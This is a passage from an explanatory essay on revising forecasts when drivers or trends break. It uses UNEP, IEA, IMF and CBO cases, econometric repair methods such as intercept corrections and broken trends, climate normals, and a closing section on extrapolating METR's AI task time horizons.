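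UNEP also knew about the withdrawal when it published. The US pledge was almost certain to lapse within three months, so the next revision was predictable, which it should not be under Nordhaus's efficiency test. That revision came in October 2026, when UNEP replaced the US pledge with projections based on current US policies, and the pledge figure rose to 2.6 °C. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes UNEP calling this "a worse outcome than expected last year" and blaming the US withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. UNEP had expected the withdrawal, however, and had estimated its effect a year earlier.

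The current-policy figure stayed at 2.8 °C, as it should have if the 2025 report had already included the US rollbacks. The report did include them, though the headline figure didn't show it. Tandon and Keating write that UNEP raised its projection of US emissions in 2030 by 1 billion tonnes, mainly because of policy reversals, but lowered its projections for China and other countries by more. The global figure therefore fell, and a reader who saw only that could easily have concluded that the US changes didn't matter.

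Changing the rule for pledges in 2026 also created a false improvement. UNEP tracks the gap between what countries promise and what their policies will achieve. Removing an ambitious promise that the US was not going to keep narrowed the gap, although no government had done more to cut emissions. Mail & Guardian reports that UNEP pointed this out and found little overall progress otherwise.

UNEP changed its benchmark in the same report because limiting warming to 1.5 °C with almost no overshoot had become impossible. The new benchmark allows warming to peak at 1.7 to 1.8 °C before returning to 1.5 °C. Under the most complete version of countries' pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the new benchmark and 25 billion tonnes above the old one. Desdemona Despair's reprint includes both numbers because UNEP drew the old pathway on the same chart as the new one. Without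 the old pathway, readers could have mistaken the effect of a looser benchmark for progress.

Other forecasters handle pledges differently. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, treats the US withdrawal as abandoning its earlier commitments and leaves them out of its totals (*The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*). Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates countries' climate plans, uses a country's expected emissions under current policies whenever its target would allow higher emissions (*Warming Projections Global Update*, 2026). A target weaker than current policies therefore can't raise the global figure.

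### The IEA's forecast and its scenarios

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a renewable energy forecast every year, and its main case takes account of each country's current policies and market conditions. In July 2025 a new US law brought forward the end of tax credits for wind and solar power, and the administration restricted permits for new projects. In *Renewables 2025*, published that October, the IEA cut its forecast for growth in US renewable capacity to 2030 by almost 50%.

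It cut the global forecast by only about 5%, partly because it raised its forecasts for India and several other countries. The policy change therefore had a much larger effect on the US forecast than on the global one. A US turbine manufacturer needed a new central forecast, while someone interested in world totals could have kept the old one and added a note about the change.

The direction of the law's effect also depended on how far ahead the forecast looked. Developers could still get the US tax credits if they started building by July 2026, so they had a reason to hurry. Early in 2026 the US government's energy statistics agency reported that developers planned to add a record amount of generating capacity that year, about half of it solar. That is consistent with the IEA's decision to cut its forecast for 2030, because projects brought forward can't be built again later. A forecaster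 who used first-year installations to judge the law's long-run effect would get the direction wrong.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, its main annual publication, looks further ahead and uses scenarios that the agency says are not forecasts. From 2020 to 2024, the closest to a central scenario was the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have formally proposed but not yet adopted. In the 2025 edition, the IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario, last published in 2019, which counts only measures already in place.

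| | Current Policies | Stated Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Policies included | Already in place | In place or formally proposed |
| Uptake of new technology | More cautious | Faster |
| World oil demand | Still rising in 2050, at 113 million barrels a day | Peaks around 2030 |
| Warming in 2100 | About 2.9 °C | About 2.5 °C |

The scenario returned after months of pressure. In July 2025, the US energy secretary had threatened that the US would leave the IEA if it didn't change how it forecast demand, and critics suspected that the agency had given in. But there is still a good argument for the scenario, because proposed policies often fail to become law and governments can repeal the ones that do, as the US had just shown. Readers who doubt that governments will keep their promises should be able to see what happens if they don't.

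The comparison is harder to interpret than the scenarios' names suggest, because the IEA changed more than the policies. The Current Policies Scenario also assumes that people and companies adopt new technologies more slowly, for example that electric cars spread little further in many countries. If the town's forecaster removed a subsidy for electric heating and also assumed that people would be slower to buy heaters at any given price, the difference between the two forecasts would combine both effects. To isolate the effect of the policies, the IEA would need a third run that changed only them.

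Assuming that today's policies stay fixed for 25 years isn't neutral either, because it means governments will stop passing energy laws, which they have never done for that long. Both scenarios are useful, but the IEA didn't assign them probabilities, so readers have to decide how much weight to give the one in which oil demand is still growing in 2050.

### A forecast dated 4 April

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes its *World Economic Outlook* each April and October, with shorter updates in January and July. On 2 April 2025, less than three weeks before the spring edition was due, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. A week later he suspended most of them for 90 days but raised the tariffs on China.

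The IMF could not produce its usual baseline because tariff policy was changing faster than its economists could run their models. Instead, it published a "reference forecast" based on the measures governments had announced by 4 April. It forecast world economic growth of 2.8% in 2025 and 3.0% in 2026, down from the 3.3% it had forecast for both years in January.

The IMF also published two other estimates. One left out the April tariffs and gave global growth of 3.2% in both years, which showed that the tariffs explained most of the cut. The other included the changes of 9 April, when a pause in tariffs looked like a major reversal in the news. Global growth in that estimate was about the same as in the reference forecast, because higher tariffs on China roughly cancelled the benefit of the pause elsewhere.

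Stating a forecast's cutoff date prevents the double counting described earlier. A finance ministry that read the report in May knew that the 2.8% forecast included the tariffs of 2 April and excluded everything announced after 4 April. With an ordinary baseline, it would have had to guess which announcements the IMF's staff had included.

The IMF then raised its forecast for 2025 to 3.0% in July and 3.2% in October. By January 2026 it put the actual figure at 3.3%, the same as its forecast before the tariffs.

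The January forecast was accurate largely because unforeseen events offset one another, so its accuracy doesn't show that the IMF should have left it alone. The reference forecast assumed an average US tariff of about 24%, but by July, after negotiations, the IMF was assuming about 17%. Companies also rushed to import goods before the tariffs began, and a boom in technology investment supported growth.

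But the outcome raises doubt about the size of the effect. If lower tariffs were the only reason for the improvement, the IMF's model was right and only its tariff assumption was wrong. If companies adapted to tariffs more easily than the model allowed, the IMF would have forecast too deep a slowdown even with the right tariff. One year of growth figures isn't enough to separate these explanations.

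### Why the Congressional Budget Office must ignore what it expects

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US Congress's nonpartisan budget adviser, must by law assume in its ten-year baseline that existing tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. If a tax cut is due to expire, CBO must assume that it will, even if both parties have promised to extend it. CBO calls the baseline a benchmark for measuring new laws, not a prediction of the deficit.

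CBO avoids unconditional forecasts because they would distort its estimates of what bills cost. Suppose tax cuts worth $4 trillion over ten years are about to expire, and CBO thinks there is an 80% chance that Congress will extend them. An unconditional forecast would include 0.8 × 4 = $3.2 trillion of lost revenue. A bill to extend the cuts would then appear to cost only $0.8 trillion, and even less if CBO were more certain that Congress would pass it. Congress could also claim to have saved $3.2 trillion by doing nothing.

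CBO would also have to predict publicly how the people it works for will vote. Faust and Wright suggested that central bank staff may avoid forecasting interest rates for the same reason. The problem is worse for CBO because one party would usually benefit from whatever it predicted.

Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, and the Republican majority wanted to make them permanent. In June 2025, CBO estimated that the Senate's bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years, measured against current law. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline that assumed the tax cuts would continue. Against that baseline, CBO found that the same bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion. The difference of almost $4 trillion came from the choice of baseline, since expected revenue and spending under the bill were the same in both estimates.

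CBO deals with the rule's main weakness by publishing estimates for alternative policies. In May 2024 it estimated that extending the expiring tax cuts would add about $4.6 trillion to deficits over the following decade, including interest. Anyone who expected an extension could add this to the baseline. CBO didn't say how likely an extension was. Its readers in Congress hardly needed to be told, since they controlled the outcome, but other readers did. An investor who treated the headline deficit as a prediction would have been assuming a tax increase that almost nobody in Washington expected.

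Congress extended most of the tax cuts in July 2025. CBO's next full baseline, published in February 2026, shows what had changed since January 2025. Projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 were $1.4 trillion higher in total:

- the July 2025 law, which contained the tax cuts and much else, added $4.7 trillion
- higher tariffs took off $3.0 trillion
- changes in immigration policy added $0.5 trillion
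- other changes took off the remaining $0.8 trillion

A forecaster who correctly allowed for the tax cuts in January 2025 would have been further from the 2026 total than CBO's baseline was, because the tariffs offset so much of the tax cuts' cost. CBO's baseline was closer by luck, and the offset may not last. On 20 February 2026, nine days after CBO published its updated baseline, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law the president had used to impose many of the tariffs did not authorize them. The administration began to replace them under other laws. CBO had assumed, as its rule required, that the tariffs in force would continue, although it was well known that the court would soon rule.

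The "current law" rule also has exceptions. CBO must assume that Social Security, the public pension system, will keep paying full benefits after its trust fund runs out, even though the law would no longer allow it. CBO must also assume that the spending Congress approves each year will keep up with inflation, because under a literal reading of the law most government departments would close when their funding expires. Congress made these exceptions because the strict rule would have given absurd results. The rule is therefore less mechanical than it sounds, but both parties find it credible because Congress set the exceptions long before the present disputes.

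### The same office, with a different rule for people

CBO also forecasts the US population, which it needs to estimate tax revenue and pension costs. How many people enter or leave the country depends on enforcement, court rulings and migrants' own decisions as well as the law, so CBO uses its judgement about how policy will work in practice.

In January 2025, a week before President Trump took office, CBO forecast that 2.0 million more people would move to the US than leave it that year. The new administration restricted entry at the border and increased deportations, and the July 2025 law provided much more money for both. CBO normally updates its population forecast each January, but this time it published a revision in September.

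| Date of CBO forecast | Net immigration in 2025 | Population in 2055 | First year in which deaths exceed births |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.0 million | 372 million | 2033 |
| September 2025 | 0.4 million | 367 million | 2031 |
| January 2026 | 0.4 million | about 364 million | 2030 |

CBO cut its estimate of immigration in 2025 by 80% but its estimate of the population in 2055 by little more than 1%. It expected immigration to recover to more than a million people a year, so in its forecast the policy change slowed population growth temporarily but lowered the population's level permanently. The missing immigrants also won't have children in the US, so the gap doesn't close when immigration recovers. If immigration stayed that low for thirty years, the population would be tens of millions smaller. The 2055 figure therefore depends far more on the assumption that policy will eventually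 return to something like normal than on the estimate for 2025.

Early evidence suggests that CBO revised its forecast in the right direction but perhaps not far enough. In January 2026 the economists Wendy Edelberg, Stan Veuger and Tara Watson estimated that between 10,000 and 295,000 more people had left the country in 2025 than had entered it. Nobody counts departures reliably, so the true figure is uncertain. CBO has also revised its projection of the 2055 population twice, both times downward, but the second revision partly reflected lower expected birth rates, and two revisions are too few to show that CBO habitually adjusts too slowly.

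Until Congress acted, CBO's budget baseline for the same months still assumed that the tax cuts would expire. The two approaches were consistent because Congress judges its decisions against the budget baseline, not the population forecast. CBO could therefore give its best estimate of the population without distorting that measure.

### Is a fixed rule worth the cost?

A fixed rule protects a forecaster from the suspicion that politics influenced the forecast. The IEA had more trouble with this suspicion than CBO did because it was free to choose its scenarios. When it brought one back under pressure, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had changed its mind or given in. CBO could tell senators that the law gave it no choice.

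The rule's other advantage is that it makes forecasts easier to compare, but only if the circumstances it depends on stay the same. UNEP used the same rule in both years, counting the pledges of countries that belonged to the agreement. Its pledge figures still became harder to compare when the US left, because the list of countries had changed. UNEP helped readers by stating separately how much of each change in its figures came from methods, from policies and from the US.

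Despite these advantages, a fixed rule can produce a predictable error. Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, has to base its forecasts on the government's stated policy. For years that policy was to raise fuel duty with inflation, but ministers have cancelled the increase every year since 2011. The forecasts have therefore repeatedly included revenue that hardly anyone expected the government to collect. Successive governments could also count that revenue when promising to meet their borrowing targets, so in this case the rule made it easier to mislead people.

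How much harm the current-law rule does depends on how the reader uses the forecast. A legislator comparing two bills needs a fixed starting point and can ignore whether it will come true. A pension fund deciding whether to buy government bonds needs the expected deficit, and the current-law figure was wrong by trillions of dollars in a direction the fund could have predicted. No single headline forecast meets both needs. CBO's separate estimates for alternative policies nearly solve this problem, and would solve it fully if someone outside the office, who doesn't have to stay neutral, estimated how likely each policy was to be adopted.

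As with other conditional forecasts, the case for keeping the old policy weakens once the decision to change it is final. By November 2025, no reader of UNEP's report was going to change the US withdrawal. Keeping the US pledge in the headline figure was formally correct but had little other benefit, and it meant the figure would soon be out of date.

| Forecast | Baseline rule | What changed | Response | Size of the revision |
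|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, warming if countries keep their pledges | Count the pledges of members of the Paris Agreement | The US gave notice in January 2025 and left in January 2026 | Caveat in 2025, central figure moved in 2026 | About 0.1 °C |
| IEA, growth in US renewables to 2030 | Current policies and market conditions | Early end to tax credits and tighter permits | Moved the central forecast | Almost −50% for the US, about −5% for the world |
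| IEA, long-term energy scenarios | Policies in place or formally proposed | US policy reversals and political pressure | Added a scenario without a probability | None, but the new scenario is about 0.4 °C warmer |
| IMF, world growth in 2025 | Measures announced by 4 April | US tariffs | Reissued the forecast under a dated condition, with two alternatives | From 3.3% to 2.8% |
| CBO, federal deficits | Current law, with fixed exceptions | Congress extended expiring tax cuts | Published the cost separately, then moved the baseline once the law passed | $4.7 trillion over ten years for the whole law |
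| CBO, US population | Best estimate of how policy will work in practice | Tighter immigration policy | Moved the central forecast ahead of schedule | −1.6 million immigrants in 2025, −5 million people in 2055 |

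## How is a trend extrapolated after it breaks?

A forecaster who knows that a driver has shifted still has to decide what trend line to draw next. Suppose a series doubles every year until year 0, when its value is 1, and every two years after that. By year 2 it has reached 2, but the old trend line has reached 4, so the old line is one doubling too high. The forecaster now has to predict year 5.

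Extending the old line gives 2^5, or 32 times the starting value. Lowering the line to pass through the latest observation but keeping its slope gives 16 times the starting value. Also cutting the slope to half a doubling a year gives 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times, which is correct. The lowered line with the old slope matches the latest observation but will be nearly three times too high in three years.

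### Why the old model keeps missing on the same side

A sound model's errors fall on both sides of zero. After a break they tend to fall on one side. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, explain why, using an autoregression, a model in which each value depends on the one before:

yₜ = γ + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here γ is a constant, ρ is the share of the last value that carries over (less than 1), and ε is a random error that averages zero. The series fluctuates around its *equilibrium mean*, μ = γ / (1 − ρ). If the latest value is y, then:

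forecast h periods ahead = μ + ρʰ(y − μ)

The gap between the latest value and the mean shrinks by the same proportion every period. Now suppose the mean moves to μ* and the forecaster leaves the model alone. The average error, meaning the outcome minus the forecast, becomes:

(1 − ρʰ)(μ* − μ)

For example, a shop's monthly sales average 100 and ρ is 0.5. A competitor opens and the average falls to 80. Once sales have settled there, the old model forecasts 100 + 0.5 × (80 − 100) = 90 for the next month. Sales are about 80, which is 10 below the forecast, and the following month's forecast is too high by about the same amount. Sales fall further below the longer-range forecasts, by about 17.5 at three months and close to 20 at a year, because in the model half of any shortfall disappears each month, while this shortfall is permanent.

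A change in ρ doesn't cause one-sided errors if the mean stays the same, but it usually moves the mean too. If the constant γ stays at 5, lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the mean from 50 to 25.

With a trend, the errors also grow over time. In the doubling series, the old trend line is too high by half a doubling after one year, one doubling after two years, and two and a half doublings after five.

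### The repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is an *intercept correction*, which adds the latest error to the model's equation from then on. For the shop, the correction is −10 a month, which lowers the long-run forecast to 80. Economists once looked down on the practice, and some called it a "con adjustment". David Hendry reportedly asked a Federal Reserve economist why he would adjust his forecasts if his model was good. Advising a British parliamentary committee in 1991 changed Hendry's mind, and he later helped explain why the corrections work.

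An intercept correction assumes that the gap will stay the same size. That is right for a level shift, but in the doubling series the gap keeps widening. If there was no break, the correction carries one period's random error into every later forecast. For example, if random errors in the doubling series are typically 0.3 of a doubling, a correction based on one year that was low by that much would make every later forecast about 19% too low.

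A *step indicator*, a variable that switches from zero to one at the break, reduces this problem by averaging all the gaps between the old line and the data since then. The gaps so far are 0.5 and 1 doubling, so the average is 0.75 doublings. Lowering the old line by that amount gives a forecast of about 19 for year 5, but the lowered line still has the wrong slope.

*Differencing* means forecasting changes instead of levels. Adding the old average growth to the latest value gives 16 again. If forecasters difference twice, they instead add the latest year's growth, which was half a doubling, and get the correct 5.7 without needing to know when or why the trend broke.

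Projecting last year's growth three years ahead magnifies random errors, because the forecast is four times the latest value minus three times the one before, both measured in doublings. If the errors in the two values are independent and typically the same size, the forecast's typical error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 times as large. A typical error of 0.3 doublings becomes 1.5, so the forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of nearly three even when nothing has changed. In Castle and colleagues' simulations, a milder form of differencing made one-step forecasts much more accurate about half the time, but it often made them worse when applied to a model that already described the break correctly.

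A *broken trend* estimates a new slope from the break onwards. It is the right method for a growth shift, but it produces the largest error if the shortfall was temporary, because the error from a false change in slope grows every year. If the series returned to its old path, the forecast of 5.7 would be too low by a factor of almost six.

Instead of choosing a new rate, a forecaster can let growth fade with a *damped trend*, in which each year's growth is a fixed fraction of the previous year's. If the fraction is 0.8, the latest value is 2, and the old rate was one doubling a year, the next three years add 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.95 doublings, which brings the value to 7.7. But this forecast limits total future growth to four doublings.

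| Repair | What it assumes | Forecast for year 5 | Cost if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The gap is temporary | 32 | None |
| Step indicator | A level shift, measured by the average gap | 19 | Some random error carried forward |
| Intercept correction | A level shift, measured by the latest gap | 16 | The latest random error carried forward |
| Damped trend | Growth fades every year | 7.7 | Too low, and increasingly so |
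| Differencing twice | The latest growth will continue | 5.7 | Recent random errors multiplied |
| Broken trend | Growth changed at the break and stays changed | 5.7 | A false slope, which matters more each year |

### Why two observations can't settle it

In year 2, the forecaster doesn't have enough data to tell whether the trend's level or its growth rate has shifted. The old line was too high by 0.5 doublings in year 1 and by 1 in year 2. A growth shift fits these gaps, but so does a single permanent drop of 0.75 doublings, which misses each by 0.25, less than the typical random error of 0.3. The level shift gives a forecast of 19 for year 5, and the growth shift gives 5.7. If growth has slowed, the gaps would grow to 1.5 in year 3 and 2 in year 4, and no single drop would fit all four well.

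Even a forecaster who knew exactly when growth had changed couldn't measure the new rate well from two observations. With random errors of 0.3, the estimated rate would typically be wrong by about 0.13 doublings a year. Over five years that compounds to a factor of 1.6, so a typical error in either direction would give 3.6 or 9.0 instead of 5.7.

Knowledge of the driver can fill these gaps. Suppose the series is the capacity of a data network, and the owner has announced that capacity will double every two years instead of every year. From the announcement, the forecaster knows the date of the break, that it is a growth shift, and the new rate. The forecaster can therefore publish a forecast of 5.7 that day, before any observation has departed from the old trend.

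The driver usually gives only a rough estimate of the new rate, which the forecaster can combine with the data. For example, the owner's budget might imply 0.5 doublings a year, give or take 0.1, while the first two observations imply 0.7, give or take 0.13. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared error gives about 0.57 doublings a year and a year-5 forecast of 7.2, compared with 11.3 from the observations alone.

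### Four breaks in British inflation

Some breaks are large enough to show up quickly in the data. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) propose a routine for these in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*. After the first large error, the forecaster marks that observation as exceptional and keeps the old trend. If the next error is even larger and in the same direction, the forecaster tests whether a step or a broken trend explains both errors, and forecasts from whichever works best.

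This approach was tested on 10,000 simulated series. If the change in growth was at least four times the typical random error, one observation after the break was enough to detect a problem more than 90% of the time. If the change was twice the random error, two observations were enough. A broken trend then forecast better than the alternatives, sometimes after a single observation. When there had been no break, using a broken trend made the forecasts slightly worse, mainly if it was estimated from one observation.

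They then applied the routine to British consumer prices from March 2021. Annual inflation began climbing in mid-2021 and was above 9% in late 2022, and the Bank of England's forecasts missed much of the rise.

| Large errors in | Repair | Forecast through | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2021 | Broken trend that gradually flattens | September 2021 | 0.15 |
| October and November 2021 | Straight broken trend | March 2022 | 0.40 |
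| April and May 2022 | Broken trend that gradually flattens | September 2023 | 0.47 |

A fourth break, in October 2023, was downward, and Castle and colleagues corrected for it after one forecast error. The forecasts in the third row are the most impressive, because they ran for more than a year and tracked inflation as it peaked and fell. The fall was partly arithmetic, since annual inflation compares prices with those of a year earlier, which were already high. But predicting it still required a roughly correct forecast of the price level.

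Castle and colleagues made all these forecasts after the event. The routine used only the data available at each date, but they already knew how the episode had gone when they designed the routine and chose between types of trend. They also dated the second break to August 2021 after seeing the errors of October and November. A forecaster working at the time would probably have done less well. Each run of accurate forecasts also ended in a break that the routine couldn't predict.

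The driver of the April 2022 break was known in advance. In early February, Britain's energy regulator announced that its cap on household energy prices would rise by 54% on 1 April. A forecaster who had read the announcement could have included the rise then, three months before official statisticians published April's prices in the middle of May. The routine needed another month after that to identify the type of break.

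### When describing the break makes the forecast worse

Castle and colleagues' 2024 paper gives several cases in which a model that included the break forecast no better than one that left it out. One was Britain's monthly economic output, which collapsed in the 2020 lockdowns. A plain autoregression fit 2020 very badly but forecast 2021 and early 2022 well. Castle and colleagues then used an automatic search that tries a step at every date and keeps the ones that pass a strict statistical test. The resulting model fit 2020 closely but forecast very badly.

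One possible reason is that steps describe a shift in the constant, γ, when the break was in ρ, which measures how strongly each value depends on the last. To allow for this, Castle and colleagues let the model's other coefficients change at the same dates as the steps. For British unemployment, the typical forecast error for 2010–2018 or shortly afterwards was 0.67 percentage points with no breaks, 0.65 with steps and 0.40 when ρ could change too. The important date was 1974, during the first oil crisis, decades before the forecasts began.

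The results for wages were less encouraging. Forecasts for 2010–2018 had a typical error of 1.9 points with no breaks, 3.4 with steps and 2.6 with the more flexible version. A simple autoregression did better than all three, with an error of 1.7. The more flexible version didn't fix the lockdown forecasts either. Treating the two or three worst months as one-off shocks did work. Castle and colleagues based that choice on a separate study of the pandemic, and they conclude that such modelling can require judgement.

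If a change in a driver alters how a series depends on its past values, subtracting a fixed amount from the forecast can make it less accurate than leaving it unadjusted.

### Climate normals and the bend in 1975

Engineers and farmers plan around *climate normals*, the official averages of temperature and rainfall. The standard normal covers 30 years. Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues (2007) showed in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends* that a 30-year average no longer describes the present climate in places that are warming quickly.

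When temperatures rise steadily, a climate normal, the average of the past 30 years, matches the temperature at the middle of the period, 14.5 years before its end. In some western US regions, winters were warming each year by about 5% of the typical year-to-year variation. At that rate, the normal is too cold by 0.05 × 14.5, or about 0.7 of the typical variation, when the period ends. US forecasters then used each normal for about another ten years, by which time the error had grown to 1.2 times the typical variation. Livezey and colleagues considered any error above 0.5 times that variation unacceptable.

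A shorter average is more up to date but noisier. For this rate of warming, an average of about 11 years was the best compromise. A straight line fitted to the whole record understates recent warming, because temperatures changed little between 1940 and the mid-1970s. A line fitted only to the years since then depends too much on where it starts. The winters of 1976/77 and 1977/78 were exceptionally cold in the eastern US and warm in the west, so a line that starts there makes the east appear to have warmed more than it did.

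Livezey and colleagues recommended a "hinge", a line that is flat from 1940 to 1975 and slopes from then on. The flat part uses 35 extra years of data to fix the level at which the slope begins. In their calculations, if random variation was independent from year to year, the hinge's error stayed acceptable for 14 years ahead, compared with 7 for a straight line fitted to the last 30 years. If the variation was modestly correlated between years, the figures were 7 and 3 years. For places with weak trends, they preferred the shorter average.

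Global temperature studies and climate models both indicated that the current warming began in the mid-1970s, so the forecaster could date the bend without searching each noisy local record for its own break. The network owner's announcement had the same advantage. But a place may not follow the global pattern. In north-central Montana, for example, winter temperatures seemed to jump in the late 1970s and then level off. If that was a real change and not noise, a hinge would overstate the current normal there.

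The US Climate Prediction Center's forecast for the winter of 1997/98 was too cold in the west, entirely because it left out the warming trend. The center used the hinge for the next two winters, and its map for early 2000 matched what happened much better than the conventional method did. That is only one season, but the calculations also support the hinge.

### Should a forecaster be conservative about trends?

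Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) argue in *Golden rule of forecasting* that forecasters should always be conservative, meaning consistent with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They started with a narrower idea, that an uncertain forecaster should predict less change, but found that it contradicted itself. If a poor country has just removed major barriers to trade, they write, cutting its growth forecast isn't conservative, because economists have reason to expect faster growth.

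They turn the rule into 28 guidelines. One is to damp a trend when it conflicts with the causes acting on the series, for example when sales have been rising but everything known about the market points to a fall. The doubling series is a milder case of this conflict. A forecaster who knows that its driver has slowed, but not by how much, would do far better with the damped forecast of 7.7 than with 32 or 16. A forecaster who also knows the new rate can use that knowledge more fully with a broken trend.

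The evidence for the rule as a whole looks strong. Armstrong and colleagues found 105 papers with relevant comparisons, and 102 supported the guidelines. Following a guideline reduced errors by 31% on average. But the evidence for damping a trend when causes conflict comes from a single paper, which also found a 31% reduction. Damping the trend of an unstable series has more support, with eight papers and an average error reduction of 12%.

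Critics accepted much of the argument but objected to applying it mechanically. *Is there a golden rule*, a commentary in the same journal issue, describes a causal model for which the conservative advice made forecasts less accurate. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, objects that the checklist leaves the amount of damping to judgement, and recommends a statistical method that estimates it from the data. That is sensible for a long, stable series, but after a recent break most of the data predate the change, so the estimate will mainly describe conditions that no longer exist.

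Armstrong and colleagues replied in *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015) that the critics hadn't challenged the rule's logic or evidence. Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2016) later tested the rule on models that predict elections, with mixed results. Shrinking the weight on each variable didn't improve accuracy, but giving all the variables equal weight reduced errors by 10%.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as knowledge. Armstrong and two colleagues dismiss the IPCC's forecasts of global warming as invalid. They cite an audit by two of the three, which found that the IPCC had broken 72 of 89 forecasting principles. But the physics of greenhouse gases is also accumulated knowledge. It implies continued warming, and temperatures have kept rising since the audit. So by their own definition, a forecast that extends the trend since 1975 is more conservative than one that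 flattens it. The advice to be conservative therefore can't settle a dispute about whether a driver has shifted, because each side will say its forecast is the one consistent with what is known.

### Reporting why the forecast moved

After repairing a trend, the forecaster has to explain the new number. Brignone and Piffer (2026), in *Structural forecast analysis*, a working paper by two Bank of England economists, divide a forecast revision into five parts:

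1. the effects of new shocks since the last forecast
2. a reassessment of earlier shocks, including how long their effects will last
3. changes in what the forecaster assumes about future shocks, if the forecast is conditional
4. a change in the estimated long-run average
5. changes in any other fixed part of the model

The simplest case has only the first part. In the shop's original model, a surprise of −10 this month lowers the forecast for next month by 5 and for the month after by 2.5. With several kinds of shock, the calculation adds up their effects.

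This can explain revisions that the latest forecast error can't. In one of Brignone and Piffer's simulations, inflation comes in exactly as forecast, yet the forecast for later periods falls. Higher demand had pushed inflation up and improved supply had pushed it down by the same amount. But the supply effect took longer to peak, so it dominated later.

They also applied the method to a small model of the British economy. In the second quarter of 2022, prices rose almost 2.25 percentage points more than the model had forecast. In the model, new supply and energy shocks accounted for only about 1 point of this, and strong demand and loose monetary policy for much of the rest. The inflation forecast fell in the next quarter, largely because earlier shocks were now estimated to have been less inflationary. From late 2021 to mid-2025, new shocks accounted for 71% of the average inflation error,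 revised estimates of past shocks for 21%, and changes in the model's fixed parts for 8%.

The split between demand and supply depends on assumptions about how each kind of shock moves prices and output, and a different model could divide the same error differently. Brignone and Piffer present the British results as an illustration of the method, not as a verdict on what caused the inflation. But a forecaster doesn't need their model to use the same headings. The town's forecaster might report a revision to the year-ten figure like this:

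| Reason | Change (GWh) |
|---|---|
| New event: the factory has closed | −24 |
| Reassessment: last year's fall in household use now looks permanent | −3 |
| New assumption: the council will approve a housing estate | +5 |
| Lower estimate of long-run growth | −4 |
| Correction to how the model counts rooftop solar power | +1 |
| **Total: from 122 to 97** | **−25** |

The engineer can now see that the closure is already included, and she can remove the 5 GWh if she doubts that the council will approve the houses. A single figure of −25 would have looked like the effect of the closure alone.

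The parts of a revision add up exactly in Brignone and Piffer's model, but they may not when growth compounds. Closing the factory alone lowers the year-ten forecast by about 24 GWh, and halving the town's growth rate alone lowers it by about 11 GWh. Together they lower it by about 34 GWh, because slower growth has less effect once the factory has gone. The forecaster should apply the changes in a stated order and keep that order in the next edition, so that readers can compare revisions.

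## How far should AI forecasts move when growth in compute or data changes?

Many forecasts of AI progress extend a series that doubles at a roughly steady rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every few months since 2019. Over the same years, AI companies have rapidly increased two of its drivers, *compute* (the amount of calculation their chips perform) and training data. If either starts to grow more slowly, a forecaster has to work out how much longer each doubling will take.

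### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because models are more reliable on short tasks.

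A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though models usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, so a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR originally gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

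The professionals are also new to each task, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the project would often finish much sooner, so the same model would have a shorter horizon if METR timed experienced employees instead.

### One chart, three slopes

In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and published three doubling times that differ only in the start date of the fitted trend. The table uses each one to project growth in the 50% horizon from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, which takes 3.4 doublings. The projections start in March 2026, when METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

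| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 22 months | January 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 14.5 months | Mid-2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 10 months | January 2027 |

The choice of window used to matter even more, because models were further from the 167-hour mark. An earlier essay, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, projected that models would reach it at the end of 2027 with a four-month doubling time and at the end of 2029 with a seven-month one, a gap of two years compared with one year now.

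In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. This barely affects the growth rate. At 88.6 days per doubling, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. Lowering the final horizon by 20% removes 0.3 of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 92 days.

Deciding whether the recent speed will last is harder. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January update, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of compute spending. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training software rewards the attempts that succeed. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that compute tenfold by diverting another 9%. Once the share reaches 50%, diverting the rest can only double it, and further growth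 has to come from more chips.

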